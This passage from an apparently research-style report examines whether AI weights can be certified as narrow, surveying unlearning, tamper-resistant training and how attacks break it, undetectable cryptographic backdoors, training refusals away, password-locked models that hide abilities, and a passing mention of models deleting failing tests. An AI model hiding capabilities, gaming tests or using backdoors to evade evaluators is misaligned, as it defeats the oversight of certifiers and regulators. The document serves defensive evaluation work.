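damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

When α is 0, nothing changes; when α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. The student then learns from the unlearned teacher until it regains about 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the material to keep. More damage makes the student more resistant but takes more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the student matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered text, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. The method needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training text, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

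The evidence on a real model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, the method slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used text amounting to 0.015 per cent of the original training data. They may be right, but nobody has shown this at the size of a commercial model.

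### Making the weights resist new training

Another group of methods tries to stop a model from becoming good at a forbidden task, whether or not it has the ability now. The oldest, *non-transferable learning*, mostly concerns image classifiers. Its developers pick a source domain, where the model should work, and a target domain, where it should fail, and minimise

L_source − λ × L_target,

where λ sets the importance of failure. This has the same form as gradient difference and a similar weakness. Early tests suggested that the block survived fine-tuning on up to 30 per cent of the source data. As Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) report in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, later researchers broke it with less than 10 per cent, using none of the forbidden images.

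The attack is even simpler when the attacker has data from the forbidden domain. *SOPHON* (2024) notes that ordinary fine-tuning on such data restores high performance there, and proposes *non-fine-tunable learning*, which aims to keep performance poor even after such training. It steers classifiers towards wrong or evenly spread answers in the forbidden domain, and image generators towards blank output. Hong and colleagues tested SOPHON and four other methods against 15 attacks and found their robustness unsatisfactory. They also surveyed eleven methods and found that none of the original papers had tested both fine-tuning on the permitted domain and fine-tuning on the forbidden one.

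TAR applies a similar idea to language models. During its training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the current weights θ, measures the harm the resulting model could do, and adjusts θ to reduce it. In symbols, it minimises

the average, over simulated attacks, of harm(attack(θ)).

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reports that the method withstood a wide range of attacks, most of them 500 steps long, with 26 kinds of attack in biosecurity alone. Results were uneven against methods that train only a small part of the model or an add-on, and against some settings absent from the simulations. Tests by Rosati and colleagues support the finding about settings, since the TAR model lasted hundreds of steps under the mildest one but failed quickly under the strongest. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible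 to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that simple attacks work against TAR and against SEAM, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and Tseng (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, tuning each attack to each model, and found that the defences largely failed.

Training against simulated attacks cannot prepare a model for every real one, so Rosati and colleagues tried to slow all further training. Their method, SpecDef, rescales some of the weights and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay practically the same. The rescaling makes the model extremely sensitive to small changes in its weights, so ordinary fine-tuning ruins the model before the blocked ability returns. Applying SpecDef to a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds.

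An informed attacker can provably undo the rescaling by making the model larger. The extra size needed grows only with the logarithm of the defender's rescaling factor, so squaring that factor only doubles the extra size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, address abilities that a model has never had. Let S be the model's score on the forbidden subject. In one small training step of size η, they show that

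rise in S ≤ η × K × g + smaller terms,

where K limits how sharply S can respond to changes in the weights, and g is the strength of the training signal in the directions that affect S. Ordinary unlearning lowers S and leaves g alone. To test this, they took a small model that knew nothing about twenty fictional authors and ran unlearning on a few facts about each one. They then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same authors. On a scale of how readily the model reproduces the facts, the score rose from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU.

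One proposed method finds the internal units that respond most when a test copy of the model learns the restricted subject, then sets them so that they pass on almost no training signal. In the reported tests, it resisted relearning better than existing unlearning methods. If other groups confirm this result, the method would help with abilities that a model can be taught through further training, which the chemistry certificate also has to cover.

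The table compares the methods for which there are figures, or at least a clear outcome.

| Method | Tested by | Ability targeted | Budget tested | What came back | Loss of wanted performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unlearning methods | Deeb and Roger | Facts from the first training run | Retraining on 628 other facts | More than 88% of the original accuracy | At most 5% |
| RMU | Che and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 16 steps, 128 examples | Score rose from 26% to 57% | MMLU fell from 64% to 59% |
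| Representation rerouting | Che and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 16 steps, 128 examples | Score rose from 26% to 66% | MMLU fell from 64% to 61% |
| TAR | Che and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 16 steps, 128 examples | Score rose from 28% to 36% | MMLU fell from 64% to 54%, and written answers became very poor |
| Distillation into damaged weights | Lee and colleagues | Korean; multiplication and division | 500 steps | At the strongest setting, no more than in a model trained on filtered text | About 5% |
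| Distillation into damaged weights | Lee and colleagues | Hazardous biology and hacking | Seven kinds of attack | Less than after unlearning alone | MMLU fell by 4.88% |
| SpecDef | Rosati and colleagues | All further training | Ordinary fine-tuning, then an enlarged model | Nothing at first; recovery within a few steps after enlargement | At most 1 point on general tests |
| Non-transferable learning | Hong and colleagues | Images from a second domain | Under 10% of the permitted images | The blocked performance | No common measure |

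### Everything outside chemistry

With one exception, these methods need someone to specify what the model should lose. Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages on hazardous biology to make a model unlearn that one subject. A company that wants a model limited to chemistry would have to collect examples of everything else, and training would leave intact any capability those examples didn't cover. If nobody thinks of military logistics, both the examples and the certifier's tests will miss it.

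Some work on non-transferable learning tries to avoid needing a list of forbidden domains. In the *source-only* version, developers have no examples from those domains, so they distort the permitted images, for instance with blur, noise or a changed style, and train the model to fail on the results. This makes sense when the other domains show the same kinds of object in another style. But if the permitted domain is chemistry, a distorted question is still about chemistry, and failure on it is little evidence of whether the model can plan a supply route.

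The retain set causes more trouble than the list. In most of the language-model experiments, a method counts as good if the model keeps its general ability, which is often protected by training on encyclopaedia articles or ordinary web pages. A narrow model is supposed to lose most of that ability. The small losses in the last column of the table would suit a developer removing one hazardous subject, but a certifier of narrowness would want large ones. The company can't move all general text to the forget set, because its chemistry model has to read English, do arithmetic and follow an argument. Separating those skills from the general ability it should lose is harder than separating Korean from English.

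A narrow model is also likely to face a different kind of attacker. Li and colleagues do not count an attack as successful if it badly damages the model's normal performance, which is reasonable when the attacker wants a capable general model with one more skill. But a customer who wants to retrain the chemistry model to write code may not care whether it can still do chemistry. The certificate would have to cover training that sacrifices chemistry, because resistance results that leave out such training would overstate the protection.

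SpecDef is the exception because it resists training in every subject. But it would also stop honest customers from fine-tuning the model on their own compounds, and it doesn't block abilities that a better prompt can bring out. An informed customer could undo it by enlarging the model.

Distillation looks more suitable, because the company could choose what to pass on. It could train a new model only on the old one's answers to chemistry questions, and the new model would not learn most of the abilities those answers don't show. Lee and colleagues did not test this, since their teacher models had lost one ability and kept the others. The new model would probably end up much like the competitor's, and each plain-English explanation in the answers would pass on some general ability. The company would also have to pay for a new training run, which it had avoided by starting from a general model.

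## Whether narrowness can be a property of the weights

The defences in the last section differed mainly in how much retraining they withstood. So if the chemistry company calls its weights narrow, the word means little until the company says how much retraining effort the narrowness should withstand. The claim changes a good deal as that amount goes from none to unlimited, and inspecting the weights cannot fully replace specifying it.

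### Which tasks a budget can reach

Let M be the model, H its scaffold and L the level, as before. The tasks within reach of a modification budget B form the set

R(M, H, B) = {t : some modification m costing at most B gives score(m(M, H), t) ≥ L}.

The chemistry certificate is true exactly when R(M, H, B) contains nothing but chemistry tasks.

A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so the set never shrinks as B increases. A task's price is the smallest budget at which it enters the set. Suggesting a solvent has a price of zero because the product already does it, while writing programs might cost $50 or $50,000. The certificate holds as long as B is below the lowest price of any task outside chemistry.

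Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a similar definition but measure the budget in bits. They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits can bring it to the score δ. The smallest such b is the length C(T_δ | θ) from the section on further training. It depends only on the weights, the task and the programming language, and changing the language shifts it by at most a fixed number of bits. Once the language is chosen, changes elsewhere in the world don't affect it.

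The dollar cost of drawing out a model's general capabilities can fall while its weights stay the same, as it did for Qwen when Shen and colleagues published their recorded repairs. Narrowness can be a property of the weights when it is measured in bits, but when it is measured in dollars, which matter more to a regulator, it also depends on the methods people know and the data they can get.

The claim is still meaningful despite that dependence. Manufacturers sell safes rated to resist a skilled burglar with ordinary tools for 15 or 30 minutes, and the rating describes the safe even though any safe can be opened given a week.

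### A budget of zero

When B is zero, nobody may change anything, so R contains whatever the product could do on the day of delivery, with one prompt and one scaffold. R therefore depends on both M and H. If L were 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, for example, the same GPT-6 Astra weights would score below it in one harness and above it in the other.

Users still choose the product's input, and the input alone can change which task a network performs. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took six networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories and left their weights unchanged. They placed a small picture in the middle of a larger one and trained only the coloured border around it. With the right border, the networks counted the white squares in the small picture with 97.6 to 99.99 per cent accuracy. The researchers had assigned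 a category to each count in advance, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. Other borders got the same networks to read handwritten digits with 95 to 97.5 per cent accuracy and to classify CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 59 to 69 per cent accuracy.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether networks trained on photographs were classifying digits by reusing what they had learned about shapes. They shuffled the pixels of the digits, which destroys the shapes, and accuracy stayed at about 97 per cent. The earlier training still mattered. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, five of the six networks correctly classified only 10 to 45 per cent of the unshuffled digits; guessing would get 10 per cent. The researchers suggest that the random weights may just have been badly scaled.

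Counting squares is far from general ability. Finding each border took between 60,000 and 300,000 training steps with full access to the weights, so borders require compute, as other modifications do. But the experiment shows that even a certificate with a budget of zero needs a rule about inputs. Without one, it is unclear whether the certificate still applies when a customer pastes in an image that somebody else spent weeks computing.

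### An unlimited budget

If the budget B has no limit, a customer can delete the certified weights and train new ones on anything. The set R then contains every task that any network can learn. Because R is the same for the chemistry model, a general model and a file of random numbers, no weights are narrow at that budget.

Random numbers can get some way even on a small budget. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that process text in a series of layers. An input layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and an output layer turns the final list into a prediction of the next token. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, filled the layers in between with random numbers, froze them, and trained only the input and output layers. With lists of 1,024 numbers, these models scored 100 per cent on four tasks:

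- adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199;
- finding a value that appeared earlier in a sequence;
- adding ten-digit numbers;
- checking whether brackets balance.

The researchers conclude that the random layers could already carry out these procedures, and that training only had to find how to encode the question and the answer.

The random models needed a large width to perform well. At a width of 16 numbers, they scored 1.3 per cent on the remainder task, compared with 97.2 per cent for a fully trained model of the same width. They also did poorly on language. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random model with about 10 million trained weights had a loss of 2.64, roughly the same as a fully trained model with 0.7 million. The better fully trained models had a loss of 1.35. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical, but their content was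 largely nonsense.

A language model's weights are a better starting point than random ones, even for data that isn't language. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the main layers of OpenAI's GPT-2 and trained only the small remainder, which was about 0.086 per cent of the weights when the task was classifying photographs. The table gives the share of correct answers.

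| Task | GPT-2's layers, frozen | Random layers, frozen | Transformer trained fully on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| Tiny photographs, ten classes | 68.2% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| Protein folds, 1,195 classes | 12.7% | 9.3% | 9% |

The last column makes the frozen model look somewhat better than it is, because large transformers are hard to train fully on such small data sets. The photograph and protein figures in that column come from smaller networks. The random layers also account for much of the result. On the digits, they did about as well as a linear formula applied to the raw pixels, and the language training added about six points.

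All these experiments reused networks for narrow tasks, so none of them shows a narrow network becoming general on a small budget. They do show that a network's original purpose is a poor guide to what someone can get it to do on a small budget.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's weights can't prove it was never trained on particular data. If they could, a certifier might avoid the question of budgets, because there would be less need to test the programming of a model that had provably never seen a line of code. They were studying whether anyone could verify that a company had removed a person's data from a model, as the legal right to be forgotten may require.

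Training proceeds in steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Suppose that an inspector has a log of every step, and that the company wants to hide the fact that it used a certain example. The company looks for another batch, without that example, whose average change is almost the same. Large batches make this easy, for the same reason that two large opinion polls of one population nearly agree. If the changes from single examples have total variance σ², the chance that the average over a batch of b examples lies further than ε from the true mean is at most

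σ² / (b × ε²).

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 10,000 therefore divides this limit by a hundred. Once the company has a substitute for every step that used the example, it has a plausible log that omits the example and produces the same final weights. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They tried it on single training steps of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and with batches of 1,000 the substitutes reproduced the logged weights to within about 10^-6.

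The proof assumes that the inspector tolerates small errors, which any inspector must do because different chips round numbers differently. It also assumes that both data sets are samples from the same source. A chemistry corpus and a collection of programs come from different sources and would usually push the weights in different directions. Thudi and colleagues add that a sufficiently varied data set could stand in for a whole class of others, but they concede that building one might be difficult. So they have not shown that chemical data alone could have produced the weights of a model that programs competently.

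The argument also concerns a model's training history, while a ban on superintelligence concerns its abilities. Two histories that end in identical weights produce models with the same abilities and the same set R at every budget, so a certifier can test those abilities without knowing which history is true. Forging does mean that a company cannot use the weights to prove it filtered out all programming text. Thudi and colleagues conclude that claims about training data need an audit of the training process.

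### Behaviour that no efficient test finds

Hidden behaviour is a harder problem for the certifier, because it concerns what the model can do. The main example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is a bank that pays a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model with a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the outcome. A customer who pays the firm learns how to alter the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

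One construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The network checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only send inputs to the network cannot feasibly find any input on which it misbehaves. The method works for any classifier, and the paper shows that the backdoor can survive further training.

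An inspector who has the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that survive full inspection, but their proofs cover only two simple designs whose training starts from a stage of random numbers, and not transformers. The dishonest firm follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can then distinguish the result from an honest model. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

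The chemistry company could use the signature method to hide a general model behind a chemistry model. A tester with no access to the weights would then see only a chemistry model, however many questions they asked. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their results for classifiers, so applying them here is an extension, but the idea doesn't seem to depend on the kind of output.

Whether programming belongs to R in that case depends on how the certifier measures the budget for modifications. If the budget is a number of bytes, programming is within reach because the key is short, and the certificate is false. If the budget has to cover the work of finding the modification, the certificate may be true for customers who only have access through the company's servers, but it is still false for the company and for anyone who buys the key. The definition of R therefore has to include an assumption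 about what the person making the modification already knows. A regulator who distrusts the company can't assume that the key is unknown.

Hidden behaviour is easier to deal with if it entered the model only through training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant labelled examples in the training data to teach the model a secret rule for when to misbehave. If this training works, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run it too and learn the rule. A rule that is too hard for the defender to reconstruct is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both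 did no better than chance.

This is of limited help to a certifier. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, and finding the first one may be the difficult part. Reconstructing a rule is also a different problem from discovering that one exists. And a company that trains its own model can write the hidden behaviour directly into the weights instead of relying on planted examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest guarding against such a company by controlling the training, for instance by having the customer supply the random numbers and requiring a proof that the company used them. They warn that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training.

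### Undecidability and finite networks

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. "Performs no task outside chemistry" is such a property, so no procedure can decide it for every program.

Rice's theorem does not rule out certifying a particular finite network. A network that reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5,000 possible inputs, and trying them all would settle what it does with each, though nobody could ever finish. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which almost certainly means that the time needed grows very rapidly with the network's size in the worst case. Particular networks may be much easier to verify, just as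 it is easy to prove that a program that always prints 7 cannot write software.

Undecidability applies if the scaffold gives the model unlimited memory and time. A model in an agent loop that can write files and read them back can, in principle, work like a general-purpose computer. Elsayed and colleagues speculated in 2018 that someone could reprogram a network with memory by finding inputs that make it do a few simple operations, such as adding one to a counter, and then combining those operations.

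A time limit removes this problem, because a system that must finish within a million steps can do only finitely many things. The same applies to modifications. The 545-byte program that raised Olmo 3 32B's score in school mathematics is one of about 10^1,312 programs of that length or shorter. With a time limit on each, a certifier could in principle run them all, so the claim is either true or false, even though nobody can compute which in practice.

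### How much the weights can hold

The size of the weights sets a lower limit on what some modifications must cost. Take the shortest program that brings M to level L on a task t, and paste M's weights into it. The combined program now performs the task with no outside model, so it can't be shorter than C(t_L). If |M| is the size of the weights file, then, apart from a small constant for the code that does the pasting,

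C(t_L | M) ≥ C(t_L) − |M|.

If a task needs a 500-megabyte program and the model is one megabyte, any modification that enables the model to do the task must add at least 499 megabytes.

This is the kind of lower bound the chemistry certificate needs. But nobody knows C(t_L) for any interesting task, and no known method could rule out a surprisingly short program for general intellectual work.

There is better circumstantial evidence from how much information weights can store. Zhong and Andreas cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that fully trained transformers can store roughly two bits per weight. Their own small model stored 2.88 bits per weight when they trained it to memorise random associations. At two bits per weight, a steering network with a million weights would hold about 250 kilobytes, while the smaller Qwen model from the *mini-coder* project, with 1.7 billion weights,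 would hold about 425 megabytes. It would be very surprising if somebody fitted general ability into the steering network plus another few hundred kilobytes, so a certifier could reasonably call that network narrow at that budget without much testing.

The first chemistry company can't use this argument, because its model has billions of weights and room for nearly everything. The argument also works better for facts than for skills. With only their input and output layers trained, the random transformers stored 0.41 bits of random associations per trained weight, but they could still add ten-digit numbers perfectly. Short procedures take little room, and some may already be available in weights that nobody trained for them.

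### Looking for absence inside a model

*Interpretability* is the study of what a network computes internally and how. If researchers could identify what each part of a model does, a certifier could look for parts that write programs and take their absence as evidence that the model can't write programs.

Inspecting a model's weights alone would not be enough to tell whether it is narrow. Zhong and Andreas trained models that added ten-digit numbers perfectly, yet the middle layers consisted of random numbers, so an inspector who examined only those layers would have seen noise. They write that attempts to understand a model by inspecting its weights, without considering its behaviour on natural data, "may be fundamentally limited".

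The researchers learned more by running the models. When the task was to find an earlier value, the layers attended to the relevant tokens in the same pattern as fully trained models do. In the remainder task, the trained input layer had arranged the numbers in a circle, as also seen in fully trained models. An inspector who knew what to look for could have recognised both patterns.

Failing to find a mechanism is therefore evidence of absence only if the method has found that mechanism in comparable models that have the ability. Suppose an inspector's method detects programming ability in ten models trained on code, including some that developers have tuned to refuse, and finds none in the competitor's model. That would be fairly good evidence that the competitor's model can't program now, but much weaker evidence about how many examples it would need to learn. To judge that, the inspector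 would have to look for abilities that speed up learning, such as following written instructions. The first company's model certainly has this ability, because chemists use it every day.

### Conversion and the from-scratch cost

A budget is easier to choose when it can be compared with F, the cost of building a general system from scratch. Let G be the cost of making the certified model general. G can't exceed F by more than a trivial amount, because one way to modify the model is to discard it and start again, so the ratio G/F lies between 0 and roughly 1. If the ratio is 1, starting from the certified weights saves nothing. If it is close to 0, most of the work of building a general system was already done in producing the weights.

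Suppose, using invented figures, that training a general system from scratch takes 10^24 FLOP and converting the first company's chemistry model takes 10^21, a thousandth as much. On H100 chips at peak speed and $2 an hour, the conversion would take 278 chip-hours and cost about $560, while training from scratch would take 278,000 chip-hours and cost about $560,000. Real training uses only part of a chip's peak speed, so both costs would be a few times higher, but the ratio would stay about the same.

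In this example, someone with less than 10^21 FLOP can't build a general system with or without the chemistry model, and someone with 10^24 doesn't need it. The certified model matters to everyone in between, which would include most universities, most companies and many individuals. Calling this model narrow at compute budgets below 10^21 FLOP would be accurate, but the certificate would protect against very few people.

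A ratio below 1 can still be acceptable, depending on how well inspectors can detect training runs. If they reliably notice runs above 10^23 FLOP, they will catch someone who starts from scratch but miss someone who converts the chemistry model. If they can notice runs as small as 10^20 FLOP, they will catch both. The certifier could require that converting a model take more compute than the smallest run inspectors reliably notice. This is easier to satisfy than a ratio of 1, and it ties the certificate to how well the ban is enforced.

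Computing is often the smaller part of the cost. By the usual estimate, fine-tuning talkie on recorded repairs took about 10^20 FLOP, or about $60 of H100 time at peak speed, while producing the recordings cost about $52,000. The certifier should therefore compare G with F separately for computing, data and skill. A model could save the person converting it very little computing but supply knowledge that is hard to buy. The 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering doesn't measure conversion, so it can't be used in place of any of these ratios.

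Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest making the same kind of comparison in bits. If the weights hold little information about a dangerous task, releasing them doesn't make the task easier. This definition is cleaner than the cost ratio F, but engineers can at least estimate F, while nobody can measure how much information the weights hold about a task.

Conversion also needs to happen only once. If a well-funded laboratory spends $1 million converting a certified model and publishes the result, anyone can download a general system. The budget should therefore be based on the resources of the richest converter who might plausibly publish, rather than those of a typical customer.

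Building a general model from scratch may not be the cheapest alternative to converting the chemistry model. Anyone can now download Qwen 3-32B, a general model, for free. Converting the chemistry model, however cheaply, would give no one abilities at that level that they couldn't already get. A certificate of narrowness is useful only if the ban also restricts general weights, or if the capability level L is set above what downloadable models can reach. Even if the ban restricted general weights, using copies that people had already saved would still be cheaper than starting from scratch.

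## How a certifier can measure what modification would add

To compare the cost of converting a certified model into a general one with the cost of building a general model from scratch, a certifier has to estimate the conversion cost. Nobody can calculate it from the weights, so the certifier has to hire people to try converting the model and record how far they get. The estimate depends on how good those people are, how long they keep trying, and what the certifier assumes about methods that nobody has invented yet.

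### A test within a fixed budget

Two documents from government bodies cover much of the procedure. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* outlines a checklist that the institute wrote for its own researchers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. Neither document is about narrowness, and the second leaves out agents and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, but most of their advice applies to the chemistry model.

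The certifier starts by writing down the budget. AISI uses elicitation experiments to work out what people with different technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing could do with a model. For the chemistry model, the certifier might consider a customer with a free afternoon, a university group with a few thousand dollars, and a laboratory that could spend $1 million and publish the result. The certifier also fixes the tasks and the level L before anyone touches the model, which researchers call preregistration. This keeps the certifier from relaxing the level, and the company from objecting to it, after seeing the score.

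The team then checks that its copy of the model works properly. The same weights can score lower if the software running them rounds numbers too coarsely or formats the conversation wrongly. The International Network recommends comparing the model's results on a few questions with published scores. A certifier should also run the weights on its own computers, because this company gains from a low score outside chemistry and could weaken the model it serves.

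Next, the team divides the tasks into three sets with no overlap. The International Network suggests two to five tasks for exploring and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Out of 200 programming tasks, that might be 4, 150 and 46. If the team picked the best of fifty prompts using the same tasks it reported scores on, part of that prompt's lead would be luck. If it fine-tuned the model on those tasks, the model might memorise the answers. The International Network calls mixing the sets "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

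The team records a baseline score for the product as delivered and runs a small pilot. It then trains away the refusals. Next it tries prompts, tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts, then fine-tuning, then combinations of all of these. AISI's checklist includes finding and fixing egregious failures. Dettmers's model, which kept miscopying function names, had such a failure.

Somebody also has to read what the model wrote. A low score may come from a misread instruction or an answer in the wrong format, and a high score from cheating, for instance if the model found the answers online or deleted the tests that its program failed. The team keeps a record of every setting it tried, including those that did not help. AISI asks for negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. If the team reports that it could not get the model to write programs, a certifier can also use these results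 to judge how hard it tried.

Finally, the team runs its best system on the set it held back. Let s(b) be the best score the team has reached after spending b. The certifier plots s against b, checks whether the curve has levelled off by the time it reaches the budget B, and certifies the model only if

s(B) + margin < L.

The margin allows for methods that don't exist yet. Without it, the certificate would cover only people who use today's methods.

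### Eight GPU-hours and a seven-figure budget

Researchers have already run tests with a stated budget, at very different scales. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gave an imagined adversary eight hours of H100 GPU time, which cost less than $36. The starting agent was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct in an existing hacking scaffold, tested on 36 puzzles from a security contest for high-school students. Each puzzle asks for a hidden piece of text, so the agent learns at once whether it has succeeded. The adversary could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge, so any gain had to come from the model itself and the feedback from the puzzles.

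The unmodified agent solved 58 per cent of the puzzles on average in one attempt. Wei and colleagues then tried five kinds of change:

- allowing more attempts;
- allowing more steps in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign its scaffold.

The best of these methods was rewriting the instructions after a failure, which needed only one extra reply from the model each time. With $36 of computing, it raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent of its starting value, to above 81 per cent. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts at other puzzles also improved results on the test puzzles. More passes through those 33 examples raised the single-attempt score on the practice puzzles but made the model's answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. Tuning for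 a single attempt may therefore produce a worse system for a customer who can make many.

Most of these gains require a situation that the adversary can reset. A login page that locks the account after several failures does not allow a hundred tries. A customer can rerun a faulty program many times but can usually file a court document only once. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing situations that can be reset separately from those that can't, and a certifier could do so too.

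Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a far richer adversary, with expert staff, good training software, specialist data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch, but OpenAI, where the team worked, was about to release that model's weights. To simulate the adversary, the team used OpenAI's internal training methods to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

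They first rewarded the model for complying with requests it had been trained to refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. Further training with a web browser improved its results on many biology tests. On one of these, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, and the trained version beat the experts' baseline. OpenAI's closed model o3 still beat the trained version on every internal biology test except one, where it was a point behind.

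The training added very little in cybersecurity, raising scores on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, taking the best of several attempts, and having the model choose among its own possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the adversarially trained model stayed below the level OpenAI calls High in both fields.

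OpenAI was testing its own model before deciding whether to release it, but the team also listed ways its tests might have fallen short. Its training data were small and incomplete, its scaffolds were simple, and it had not tried restoring the text that OpenAI had filtered out of the first training run. Most of the model's cybersecurity failures came from poor general skills. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up too early. A certifier of narrowness would worry about exactly those skills, and better scaffolds can sometimes make up for a lack of them. So the result is fairly good evidence about what more training would add to this model, but weaker evidence about what better scaffolds would add.

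### Whether the curve has levelled off

Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to increase the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. Many of the evaluations they reviewed used a fixed number of attempts, such as 12 for o3 and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

It is easy to stop too early. Wei and colleagues note that the success rate after k attempts often follows a curve that can be written as

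R(k) = exp(−a / k^b),

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. Suppose that b is 0.5 and that a is 0.545, which gives a success rate of 58 per cent at one attempt. The rate is then 84 per cent at ten attempts, 95 per cent at a hundred and 98 per cent at a thousand. Between twenty and thirty attempts it rises by only two points, so the curve looks almost flat on an ordinary graph, although another eight points are still to come. The certifier should therefore plot effort in tenfold steps and look for a whole tenfold increase that adds almost nothing.

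Even a curve that has levelled off describes only the methods the team used. More attempts with the same prompt would not have shown Wei and colleagues what rewriting the prompt could do. The choice of training data can matter as much, as it did for Shen and colleagues. The certifier should ask for curves that have levelled off from several different methods, and should keep some of the budget for a second team that has not seen the first team's ideas.

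### What people could get, and what the model will do

The tests by Wei and colleagues and by Wallace and colleagues estimate what people could get out of a model. The estimate is sound if the test team is at least as capable as the people the certifier worries about, which the certifier can judge by comparing staff, skill, data and money. Twenty specialists with $1 million are probably as capable as any single customer of the chemistry company, but not as capable as everyone who might download published weights over the next five years, and they can't use next year's methods. The estimate therefore also assumes that methods and access won't change after the test. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the certifier can repeat the test when methods improve, and the company can withdraw the model if it fails.

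Elicitation can also estimate the most that a model will do in ordinary use. The chemistry model might decline every programming question in an examination, then write programs during a long conversation about reaction data because something in the conversation overrides its refusal. The certifier can't test every conversation, but it can train a copy of the model to perform as well as possible and treat the copy's score as an upper limit on what the original will do.

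That inference rests on assumptions about the training:

- The training must reward better work. If human graders can't tell good work from excellent work, or if people write the example answers and the model could do better in its own way, training may pull the model down to the human standard.
- The practice tasks must include the kind on which the model falls short. If it falls short on only one task in a thousand, a team with a hundred practice tasks will probably miss it.
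- The training must actually find the better behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model sometimes does already, and fine-tuning on examples may need more of them than the team can afford.

Comparing the size and skill of the two sides would not answer these questions, because no human adversary is involved. A zero-budget certificate depends mostly on this second kind of estimate, because the model's inputs still vary even when nobody modifies it. As the budget grows, what people could do with the model matters more.

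### Testing the testers

If a team finds no programming ability in a model, the model may have none, or the team may be bad at finding it. The certifier can check by testing the team on models whose hidden abilities the certifier already knows. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

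Under one definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but a prompt that provides the ability itself doesn't count. A model that translates French words when asked to act as a professional translator has the skill, but one that succeeds only with a French dictionary in the prompt may not. This definition is close to the distinction between revealed and supplied abilities, and it helps a team decide which results to count.

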